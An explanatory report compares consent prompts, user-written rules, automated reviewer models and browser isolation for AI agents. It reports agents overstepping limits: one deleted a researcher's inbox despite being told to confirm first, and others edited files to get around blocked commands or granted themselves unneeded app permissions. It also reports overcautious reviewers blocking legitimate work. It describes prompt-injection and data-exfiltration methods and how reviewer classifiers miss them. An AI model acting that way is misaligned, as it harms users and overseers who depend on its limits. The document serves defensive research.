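The proposal is at an early stage. The engineers have published an "Intent to Prototype", a notice required before developers add code for a new feature to Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. According to a mailing-list exchange with Harrelson (2023), a public trial or a release needs another notice. Infobae reports no release date and no description of the approval screen. Google hopes other browsers will adopt the same mechanism. The limits would apply only to agents that connect through a restricted session,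 and Google's engineers complain that many agents now use low-level protocols or test settings that give them unrestricted access.

### Consent for other people's data

A mailbox contains information about people who never see the consent prompt. Harlow Paper's invoice may include the name and direct number of someone in its accounts department, and a search for the supplier may bring up a colleague's complaint about that person. The user can give the agent access to the account, but can't consent for everyone who has written to it.

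Web standards offer little help to the user's correspondents. W3C's finished note, *User Agents* (2026), states that software acting for a user should put the user first when interests conflict. This is a good rule when a browser maker or advertiser wants the user's data, but it also favours the user over a correspondent.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that controls personal data must be able to show that it handles the data lawfully, fairly and transparently. If an employee gives an agent access to a work mailbox, the company would presumably have to account for what the agent reads and discloses there, even if the employee approved the agent's actions.

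Responsibility is harder to assign when the user's agent passes the job on, for example by handing the invoice to another company's agent that specialises in billing disputes. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report the conclusions of a three-day workshop of 30 experts, held in Valencia in March 2026. They note that existing laws assign duties to roles, such as the provider or deployer of an AI system, and that these roles don't fit neatly when a task passes through several companies' models and tools. They call for research on how to divide responsibility along such a chain, including when a duty to monitor, intervene or compensate should pass from one party to the next.

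They also set conditions for human oversight that most users could not meet after such a handover. The person needs the power to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure for escalating or correcting a problem. Someone who sees only the final message "Query submitted" may have none of these, and another company may control the logs they would need.

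A handover should therefore need its own approval, naming the new agent and the data it will receive. The new agent should get no more than the task requires, and any withdrawal of consent should apply to it too. Emily's case shows how to involve another person when the law or an organisation gives that person a say. Her confirmation lets the agent submit a request, the dashboard's approver decides whether she gets access, and the system rechecks her eligibility before granting it. There is no equivalent approver for a stranger's phone number in an email, and asking every correspondent would be impractical.

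Records of approvals create a privacy problem too. Investigators need to know what the user saw and agreed to, but Jenkins and colleagues warn that detailed logs can become a form of surveillance. They suggest restricting access to incident records, disclosing only the relevant parts, and keeping routine data under different rules from evidence. A full record of the Harlow Paper prompt, for example, would contain the mobile number the user had chosen not to send.

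## Can fewer or better-placed questions protect more?

Even if a browser enforced every answer exactly as the user gave it, its designers would still have to decide how often it should ask. Eleven prompts for one invoice are too many to read carefully, and a single prompt at the end comes too late if the page sends text as the agent types. Designers have tried asking only before risky steps, asking once about a whole plan, applying rules the user wrote beforehand, and treating the user's own click on a browser-controlled button as a sign of consent.

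### Asking only about risky steps

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a three-tier approach to consent. The agent carries out routine, reversible actions such as web searches without asking, and logs them. For medium-risk actions, it shows a notice and gives the user a short time, perhaps 30 seconds, to cancel. It stops and waits for an answer only before steps that are high-risk, costly or irreversible.

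Under this scheme the invoice task might need one prompt, at step 10, or two if the browser treats typing as sending. The cancellation window protects only someone who is watching the screen, and people often delegate a task so they can do something else.

Sorting steps by type also ignores what the agent has already done. The guide puts reading files in the lowest tier, which would presumably include reading email. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026), Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, warn that risk concentrates when one agent has sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The invoice agent has all three once it has opened the mailbox. Visiting an unfamiliar website reveals little before then, but afterwards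 the web address itself could carry private data out. A trigger that tracked what the agent had read could therefore allow an ordinary search without a prompt and prompt the user at step 6.

Rittenhouse and Johnson also advise sending high-impact actions to a person whatever the system's confidence score, and letting low-impact actions run unattended only when confidence is high. This is sensible because a model misled by hostile text may still have a high confidence score.

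The guide suggests that software could learn which actions to ask about, for example by no longer asking about web searches if the user always approves them. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect only fatigue.

### What selection could gain

In a hypothetical case, an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. The software shows the user either every request or only the 100 it considers risky, which include 8 of the harmful ones.

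| | Show all requests | Show 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests shown | 10 | 8 |
| Share of those that people refuse | 5% | 17% |
| Harmful requests stopped, on average | 0.5 | 1.36 |
| Harmful requests that go ahead | 9.5 | 8.64 |

The two refusal rates come from testers in Anthropic's coding study, late and early in a session. The illustration assumes that the 100 prompts are spread over enough sessions that people keep refusing at the higher rate.

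Selection helps if it shows users more than about 29% of the harmful requests (5 ÷ 17), or at least three of the ten. That threshold is low, but the gain is small. More than eight harmful requests go ahead with or without selection, and even if a perfect selector showed users all ten, they would refuse only 1.7. To stop half of the ten, users would have to refuse about 63% of the eight they saw.

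The gain also depends on people paying more attention when software asks less often. If they still refused 5% of requests, showing them 100 would stop 0.4 harmful ones on average, slightly fewer than showing them all 1,000. This could happen if the lower refusal rate comes more from trust in the agent than from repetition.

A stronger reason to ask less often is that each prompt can then be longer. Volunteers typically spent 33 seconds on Hossain and colleagues' consequence prompt. At that rate, 1,000 prompts would take more than nine hours, and 100 would take 55 minutes.

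### One approval for a whole plan

An agent that offers a plan for approval can also ask its questions before it changes anything. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), which describes a prototype for Microsoft Excel, explains that this lets users catch wrong assumptions early.

An agent has to search the mailbox before it can ask which of Harlow Paper's two invoices the user means, but a malicious email it reads there may influence its plan.

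Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of its plans, so people do engage with them, but how much an approved plan restricts the agent varies a great deal. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a planner whose plans include the goal, the files to be changed, the steps and the risks. The user either approves the plan or asks for a revision. After approval, the agent can use all its tools, including those that write files and run commands. The plan states what the agent intends to do, but approving it places no technical limit on what the agent does next.

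*Osprey* (2025), a framework for agents that operate safety-critical equipment such as a particle accelerator, gives the user finer control. The agent produces a complete plan before it uses any tool, and operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps. This suits a control room, where trained staff know what each step does. For a person asking about a delivery charge, it would be more like the eleven prompts again, all on one screen.

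Plan approval puts the question at the start of the task, and a prompt on the "Submit" button puts it at the end. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmation at the end with confirmation at points chosen during the task. In an experiment with 48 participants, the intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. This is likely because users catch a mistake before the agent has built further steps on it. The comparison covers time and preference, so it doesn't show that people caught more harmful actions. For the invoice, an intermediate check would come after the agent has chosen the message and before it types anything.

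An agent can also plan its work so that it needs to ask fewer questions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives an example from PRUDENTIA, the system that asks users whether to override its default rules. A user wants a summary of one day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. The calendar tool returns the appointment descriptions as placeholders, which keeps possibly hostile text away from the model until the agent opens them. The agent determines that it won't need a privileged tool after opening them, so it has no reason to ask the user. It can't avoid asking in the invoice task, because it has to read an email and then send something to another company.

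### Rules written in advance

A rule lets the user decide whether to allow an action before the agent requests it. In *AC4A* (2026), a research system for controlling what agents can reach, the user can write "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule". A model turns this into an exact permission, which the user can check and change before it takes effect. When the system denies access, it shows the user which permission is missing. However, if two permissions overlap, removing one may leave the access in place, and the user has to notice this.

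Telling an agent in the conversation to ask first does not guarantee that it will. Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether enforced rules protect people better than prompts. The study is unusually relevant to browser agents because it used everyday tasks and excluded people who work in the software industry. Yan recruited US residents online on 4 and 5 August 2026 and analysed the answers of 113. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, travel and errands, with no attacker involved. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's goals. The other seven were overreach, actions the user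 had not asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

One group of 34 participants approved or denied every action. For a second group of 44, a model reviewed the actions first, let eight run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group, of 35, wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

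| | Approve every action | Model decides which to ask about | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

People with rules blocked the least. After adjustment, Yan estimates that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than people with model review, though only the first difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance. The assistant completed 94.1% of the necessary actions when people approved each one and 96.9% with model review. Completion was also high with rules, though Yan does not claim that the three designs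 had equal completion rates.

The rules gave poor protection mainly because people put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for everything. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 at the time, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

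Part of the gap in approval rates is because people who wrote "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so the people who did answer those prompts were more permissive. This can't explain the overall result, because the 40% in the table already includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who wrote rules assumed that any request that reached them had passed some test, but Yan did not ask them why they approved.

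Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Approvals to read private messages are harder to explain. Among people who had set private information to "ask", 17 of 23 let the assistant read the messages, compared with 12 of 34 in the group without rules. A "never" rule would have blocked every private-data action in the study without stopping anything necessary, but participants could not know that when they wrote their rules. Other "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions in total.

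The study has weaknesses. Participants had none of their own money or messages at stake, and they finished in about 11 minutes. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the first random assignment. Among the 94 people from the original assignment, the gap between the rules group and the group that approved everything was slightly larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had written rules.

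The model-review group comes closest in these studies to testing risk-based prompting with an ideal trigger. People in this group saw 10 prompts instead of 18, and those 10 included every case of overreach, yet they blocked no more of it than people who saw all 18. A session of 18 prompts may be too short for fatigue to matter, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts over a long day.

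Real rules would also be less reliable than those in the study, where researchers had sorted each action in advance. Yan built software in which a model reads the description of an agent's tool and decides which rule applies. In a simulation, "never" rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan did not test descriptions written to deceive the model, and considers the software too unreliable to act as a security barrier by itself.

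### Comparing designs with simulated users

In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of designs, with software answering the prompts in place of real users. They built six "permission assistants" that involve the user to different degrees, and tested each in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user.

Researchers found that answers from the user can greatly improve privacy and security. In one example, a message asks an agent to forward the details of a family reunion, and the user may be the only one who knows whether the sender is a relative. They also report that AI help with decisions can reduce the user's mental effort, that designers have to allow for permission fatigue, and that no design was best in every setting.

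One of the six turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, the evaluation showed that a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one.

Simulated users make such comparisons easy to run and repeat, and they let researchers vary a user's carelessness directly. The results depend on how well the simulation captures real behaviour, though. Simulated users don't tire, so any fatigue they show is whatever the researchers assumed. Yan's participants wrote cautious-looking rules and then approved more, which a designer might not have thought to simulate.

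### A button the user presses

Websites have long been able to trigger a permission prompt from a script, for example as soon as a page loads. According to Chrome for Developers' *Rethink web permissions* (2025), people then wonder why a site wants their location, refuse, and later struggle to reverse the refusal. Chrome's team proposed a browser-controlled button that the site places in its own page. The site can adjust the button's style, but the browser sets the core text and icon, so a page can't disguise a camera request as something else. The browser asks for permission only after the user clicks the button, which is evidence that the user wanted the feature at that moment.

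Chrome has since replaced the general proposal with specific buttons. It added one for location in version 144 (Chrome for Developers, *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element*, 2026), and *Introducing the &lt;usermedia&gt; HTML element* (Viana and Le, 2026) announced one for the camera and microphone in version 151.

In early trials, the general button made access easier to grant. After Zoom introduced it, failures to turn on the camera or microphone fell by 46.9%. At ZapImóveis, a Brazilian property site, 54.4% of users who had earlier refused to share their location agreed when they tried a feature that needed it. These figures measure how often people got a feature working. That is a reasonable goal for a video call or a map, but a design that made people careless would improve the figures too.

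The location and camera buttons don't cover what an AI agent reads or sends, but the same idea could apply there. A browser could put a button labelled "Let the agent use this message" beside each email. The user would find Harlow Paper's invoice and click its button, and the agent would get that message without entering the mailbox. This would remove steps 2 to 4, along with the risk that the agent reads a medical letter on the way. However, the user would have to do the searching, which was part of the job they wanted to hand over. The design suits tasks where the user knows which item the agent needs, but it doesn't help with requests like "find every invoice I haven't paid".

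Like any consent dialog, such a button would have to reject the agent's own clicks. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) studied AI agents that operate phone apps and answer the permission pop-ups themselves. Some models readily granted access that the task didn't need. When told to check first whether the task required the permission, the permissive models granted much less unnecessary access, but two of the four model families also refused more of the access they needed. A stricter four-step instruction nearly eliminated unnecessary grants in every model, but necessary grants also fell substantially.

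### Steps the user did not foresee

The main objection to broad rules and plans is that they can authorise steps nobody had in mind. Approving "query the delivery charge with Harlow Paper" might seem to cover adding a mobile number to the form, or accepting new terms that the site requires before it will take the query. Products can widen a permission further. According to *Manage agent permissions*, Android Developers' guide to Google's Gemini agent for programmers, granting a high-level permission such as writing files also authorises all the related smaller tools. Salerno and colleagues ask for software that separates what an agent may do from what the user meant it to do, because an agent can stay within its permissions and still exceed its task.

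Yan's results suggest that the objection can be overstated. Broad "allow" rules let through 15 unrequested actions, while people's decisions in the moment let through 133. But there were only ten such rules, and every action they covered went ahead, so they would have let through more if more people had chosen "allow".

Designers can narrow the permission to fit the task. In October 2026, Microsoft announced a feature for businesses called Dynamic Permissions. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions* (2026), an agent gets only the authority an approved task needs, and that authority can shrink or expire as the task changes or ends. Higher-impact actions can still require a person's approval. This would keep an agent out of unrelated systems, but Harlow Paper's form is part of the task, so an instruction hidden on that page would still reach an agent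 allowed to type there.

Software can also disregard rules that are too broad. In Auto mode, Anthropic's coding agent ignores any "allow" rule that would let it run arbitrary code, such as permission for every Python command, and has an automated reviewer check those commands instead. For consumers, Yan proposes that after several approvals for the same recipient, the software could suggest a rule for that recipient only, which the user would confirm, and keep asking about new recipients. Someone who queries Harlow Paper's invoices every month would then see fewer prompts, but the software would still ask about the stranger's website in the hostile email.

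An agent could also ask the user again when its work departs from the plan. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), the agent asks before carrying out a plan only if an important choice remains open. Before reporting its results, it must also review any tool failures and significant changes to the plan. This review helps the user judge the result, but it comes too late to stop the agent from submitting a form. It also relies on the agent to notice that it has departed from the plan. A browser could detect some departures with ordinary code by storing the sites and data in the approved plan and stopping when the agent tries to use others.

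When software can reverse a change, it may be better to let the agent make it provisionally. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes research on systems in which agents act tentatively before they have approval and undo the action if the user later refuses. The user would then judge an actual result, as YoloFS allows for file changes. An agent could draft the whole query to Harlow Paper this way, provided the draft stayed in the browser and none of it reached the supplier's page.

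## Can a second AI model approve actions for the user?

A second AI model can approve most actions for the user, and in some products it already does. It doesn't get tired, but it makes mistakes, and people disagree about whether its approval can replace the user's.

### How a reviewer works

Chrome's reviewer is called the User Alignment Critic. As Parker describes it, one Gemini model reads the page and proposes the agent's next action. Before the browser carries it out, the critic, a separate model also built with Gemini, judges whether the action serves the user's stated goal. If the critic vetoes the action, it sends feedback and the first model has to revise its plan. After repeated failures, the first model can return control to the user.

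The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no raw web content, so a malicious page cannot send it instructions directly, but this also limits the errors it can catch. If hidden text told the agent to take Harlow Paper's invoice to a stranger's website, the critic could detect that the site is unrelated to the request. A variant of the critic checks each new site before the agent visits it. But the critic can't detect that £510.00 is the invoice's subtotal rather than its total, because it has no access to the invoice.

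Chrome uses the critic in addition to its consent prompts. Parker gives no figures for how many harmful actions the critic stops or how many harmless ones it vetoes.

Claude's auto mode uses a reviewer in place of most prompts. Anthropic explained the version in Claude Code in March 2026:

1. The agent opens a file or web page, or receives the output of a tool. Before the text reaches the agent, a program scans it for attempts to hijack the agent. If it finds one, it adds a warning but still passes the text on.
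2. The agent proposes an action. Claude Code allows some actions without review, including reading files and editing files inside the project folder, where programmers can usually inspect and reverse changes.
3. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. Its first pass gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first pass objects, the classifier reasons through the same case at more length and makes the final decision.
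5. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running with no user to ask, it stops.

With the second pass, the system blocks fewer harmless actions but misses more dangerous ones. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two passes together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the share of dangerous actions missed rose from 6.6% with the first pass alone to 17% with both. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two passes could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

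The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on the overeager cases when it was given everything. When it was given only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

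OpenAI designed Auto-review, the reviewer in Codex, differently. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically reads the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and tool outputs, and can look up missing facts. This makes it better able to tell where a value came from, but can also expose it to hostile text.

Auto-review also has less to review because Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. The reviewer considers only requests to go beyond those limits, such as opening a new website in a browser. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found another way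 to continue in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

### How far reviewers have replaced prompts

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers and recommended using it in isolated environments, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. By August, when auto mode became Claude Code's default, Anthropic advised users to review actions personally only for high-stakes changes to live systems. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the built-in default on every plan from version 2.1.283. A downloaded project can't switch it on through its own settings file.

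Anthropic scheduled the same change in most Claude apps for the last week of October, and promised to email administrators of business accounts before the change reached them. This was a larger step than the August change, because many people who use Claude's other apps are not programmers. Anthropic says the safety data it published in August applies specifically to Claude Code.

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than under manual approval, and that most of the text processed by the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI was processed with Auto-review on. Users outside the company have to turn it on themselves. Even with Auto-review on, Codex asks the user before it takes control of a desktop program.

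### Anthropic's evidence

In the study of 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked many more plainly dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic published three other sets of results with the study.

The company examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, limited to accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live company database. It also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained unrequested harm rated 7 or higher, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher in manual sessions at every level of severity.

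These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say how often it flagged sessions in each mode. If its systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two modes would have had the same overall rate of serious harm. Users also chose their mode, since auto mode was not yet the default, so the two groups may have differed in how careful they were or how risky their work was. The comparison is more relevant than a staged test because the harm occurred in real work, but it can't show that the reviewer caused the difference.

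Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested how often the classifier missed attacks. Over two weeks it inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code project was public or private. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

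Most of the improvement apparently carried over to the unseen attacks, which are the most important test. If the classifier had started with the same 12% miss rate on them, those changes would have left it missing nearly 8%. But Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is a poor estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the added information made the classifier block more harmless actions.

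Anthropic commissioned the third test from Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems. The test ran 72 scenarios 10 times each. In each scenario, hidden instructions directed an agent to do something irreversible, such as leak data or commit fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

This result is weak evidence of how well the reviewer works, because the models resisted almost all of the attacks without it. With both the prompts and the classifier switched off, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models. If three models each faced 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160, and a fall from two to none could be chance.

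Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, while a real attacker can tune them against the current one. Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that a security researcher got Claude Code in auto mode to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of his attempts, and that Anthropic told the researcher the behaviour was working as designed.

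The results for OpenAI's model are better evidence that a reviewer can help. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access to the computer and 5.83% with Auto-review. But full access also removes the sandbox, so isolation may account for some of the difference. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures.

All the agents in these tests used a browser, which makes the results more relevant to the invoice task than most studies of coding agents. But Trajectory Labs connected the models to Chrome through its own software and did not test the safeguards built into the model makers' own extensions. Nobody has published a comparable test of auto mode in Claude in Chrome.

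### Independent tests

Anthropic's classifier did much worse when outside researchers tested it on unclear requests. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for work that keeps a company's servers running. Each made the user's goal clear but left open which resources to touch, how widely to act, or how much risk to take. Claude Code in auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

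One reason is that many actions never reached the classifier. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows automatically. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often edited a file to get the same effect. Among the 160 actions the classifier did examine, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

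Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they chose unusually ambiguous requests. They also tested the system in April, before Anthropic improved it. Still, the result shows a weakness in using a reviewer for unclear requests. A second model can only guess again about Harlow Paper's two invoices, whereas asking the user would settle the question.

A reviewer can also miss harm that isn't visible in the command, the same problem that makes coding prompts hard for people to judge. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which an ordinary request leads the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. In one, the user asks for a database update, and the command `make migrate` also deletes three tables. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks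 under Claude Code's auto mode, compared with 71.6% for an agent that ran everything unreviewed.

The same paper tests a remedy called Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox with no network, gives a reviewer a short report of what changed, and keeps the changes only if the reviewer approves. When Wu, Chen and colleagues replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and Caper blocked 2.0% of the harmless twins. Tested outside Claude Code and without the report, the same reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the twins. Like YoloFS, Caper can't preview the submission of a supplier's form, because that takes effect outside the sandbox.

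In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested their own reviewer, a second model that answered permission requests from six coding products. Maintenance notes in the project presented harmful steps, such as clearing a queue of jobs, as necessary. Without review, 95.6% of the checks for harmful effects found one. With the reviewer, 29.2% did.

| Tester | Agent's model | What the percentage counts | No reviewer | Automated reviewer |
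|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Latest Claude models | Successful attacks | 0.09% | 0% |
| Trajectory Labs | GPT-5.6 Sol | Successful attacks | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Zhu and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | Harmful effects found | 95.6% | 29.2% |
| Wu, Chen and colleagues, varied coding tasks | GLM-5.3-Flash | Tasks that ended in harm | 19.7% | 14.8% |
| Wu, Chen and colleagues, tools with hidden harm | GLM-5.3-Flash | Tasks that ended in harm | 71.6% | 62.7% |

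The rows measure different things, so only the change within each row is informative. The reviewer helped most when the agent was easy to mislead and the harmful step was visible in the request. It helped little when the harm was inside a tool or when the agent's own model already resisted almost all the attacks.

Both independent studies used cheaper models than the makers use. Wu, Chen and colleagues ran auto mode's rules with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model as the agent, and they apparently ran the unreviewed agent in software other than Claude Code. Zhu and colleagues used only two tasks for this comparison. Both studies are therefore better evidence of how reviewers can perform than of how Anthropic's product performs today.

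Review also reduced how much legitimate work agents completed. In Zhu and colleagues' test, agents passed 77.1% of the checks on that work with a reviewer and 95.4% without one. On the varied coding tasks, review lowered the share completed without harm from 57.4% to 44.0%. Anthropic's 0.4% rate of false blocks comes from routine work by its own staff, where a reviewer is less likely to block an action.

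### Whether a model's approval is consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), the classifier treated this as permission for a command that overwrites the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. It acknowledged that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

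A more basic objection applies even to a reviewer that makes no mistakes. Yan argues that an automated gate makes decisions that users never specified. For example, Harlow Paper's form has an optional field for a mobile number. A reviewer can judge whether it is normal to give a supplier a phone number, but not whether this user minds giving theirs. If the reviewer allows it, the user has shared the number without choosing to.

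The user may not know that a model made the choice. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) says he had already switched to auto mode and liked it, but points out that a default also covers everyone who never thought about it. Anthropic shows a notice when the default changes, which gives some protection if people read it. A product can also skip the question without notice, as in Michael and Roesner's test of Claude, where an email draft went ahead without the prompt that its setting should have triggered. On OpenAI's forum, a user who found the reviewer in their usage figures asked whether they could turn it off (*What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*), though one post can't show how common such confusion is.

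A reviewer can also overrule the user. If Auto-review denies an action, a Codex user can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse if its policy does not leave that decision to the user. Anthropic's classifier never approves some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. These limits make sense as protection against a hijacked agent, but they enforce the company's or employer's policy rather than the user's wishes.

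Defenders of automated review answer that the prompts it replaces were not producing real consent either. Trębacz and colleagues observe that users approve commands without fully understanding them, because they are tired, lack the expertise, or both. Others give up on prompts and switch to full access, or write rules that allow almost anything. Anthropic makes a similar argument based on its study of testers. Without a model reviewing the agent's actions, these users would approve them reflexively or not check them at all.

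This is a good argument that reviewers can make people safer, but it doesn't make the reviewer's decision the user's. Neither a habitual click nor a classifier's approval is informed consent. But someone who usually clicks through prompts can still stop at one that mentions their bank, while with a reviewer they get that chance only if the reviewer objects.

People can, however, consent to having someone else decide. A manager who lets an assistant handle supplier queries has not approved each email, but has agreed to the arrangement and can end it. A user could delegate to a reviewer model in the same way, provided they know it is there, understand roughly what it lets through, and can keep some decisions for themselves. Choosing auto mode after reading what it does comes close to this, but most people will get it as a default, which is much weaker consent.

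A reviewer can also refer only doubtful actions to the user, as in Yan's experiment. However, people there approved 46% of the unrequested ones, so referral brought back the weaknesses of prompts. A reviewer that blocked them all would have protected people better by the study's measure, but it would also have refused the call to the airport, which 37 of the 44 participants allowed.

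## How do prompts compare with technical isolation?

Consent prompts and automated reviewers both depend on a correct judgement when the agent proposes an action. Isolation instead limits what the agent can reach. An agent that can't open the user's bank account can't send money from it, even if a malicious web page persuades it to try. Isolation protects people partly by blocking useful tasks too, such as paying a bill from that account.

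### Separate profiles and sandboxes

In the simplest form of isolation, the agent works in its own browser profile, without the user's logins. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes attacks the company carried out on several unnamed agentic browsers whose agents automatically reused the user's cookies. In one, text on the web told the agent to open a service where the user was signed in, find the name shown there, and visit an address such as john.wikipedia.org. The computer has to look up that address even though no such page exists, so anyone watching unencrypted lookups learns the name. In another, the agent opened a sign-in link that silently logged the user in to an account the attacker controlled, where the user might then enter private information.

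Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser instance that can't access the user's cookies, history or stored data. The first attack would then have no account to read, and the second would change only the agent's own browser. An attacker could still extract whatever the user had typed into the conversation.

A logged-out agent can't open the mailbox, so the invoice task stops at step 2. Trail of Bits suggests asking users to sign in again inside the agent's browser when the agent needs an account, and acknowledges that this adds friction. Signing in also gives the agent access to every message in the mailbox, so only the accounts the user hasn't signed in to stay protected. The user could instead download the invoice and give the agent only that file. This keeps the rest of the mailbox private, but the user has to do steps 2 to 5.

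A sandbox, which limits an agent's access to files and the network, can spare the user many decisions. In OpenAI's sample of Codex actions, about 93% stayed inside the sandbox, so nobody had to approve them. Sandboxing probably reduces prompts by less than that, because coding agents run many harmless steps without asking even when they have no sandbox.

A browser agent needs network access, so its limits have to specify which websites it may use. Data can leak even when that list is short. The john.wikipedia.org trick gets past any list that accepts every address ending in wikipedia.org. Trail of Bits also got data out through Google searches, by combining it with rare search terms that an attacker can monitor in the statistics Google gives to site owners.

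### Limits on which websites the agent can read or use

The same-origin policy in browsers stops a page from reading the content of a page with a different origin, meaning a different combination of scheme, host and port in its web address. An agent can undo this protection because it reads pages from many origins into one conversation and can then type what it has read into any of them.

Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent's conversation. The browser would keep a list of the origins the agent had loaded content from. While the list was empty, the agent could make any request. With one origin on the list, it could make requests only to that origin. With two or more, it could make none, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model's output.

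Under this rule, once the agent had opened the mailbox, it could not open Harlow Paper's website. Giving it the invoice as a file would not help, because each file counts as a separate origin. The rule is simple enough to enforce with ordinary code, but it blocks every task that carries information from one site to another, and such tasks are much of the reason to use an agent.

Google chose a looser limit for Chrome. Under the design that Parker published in December 2025, called Agent Origin Sets, the agent can carry information between sites that are relevant to the same task:

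1. The agent's planning model proposes the websites it needs. Chrome's gating function, which never sees content from the web, sorts the relevant ones into read-only origins and read-writable origins, where the agent can also click and type.
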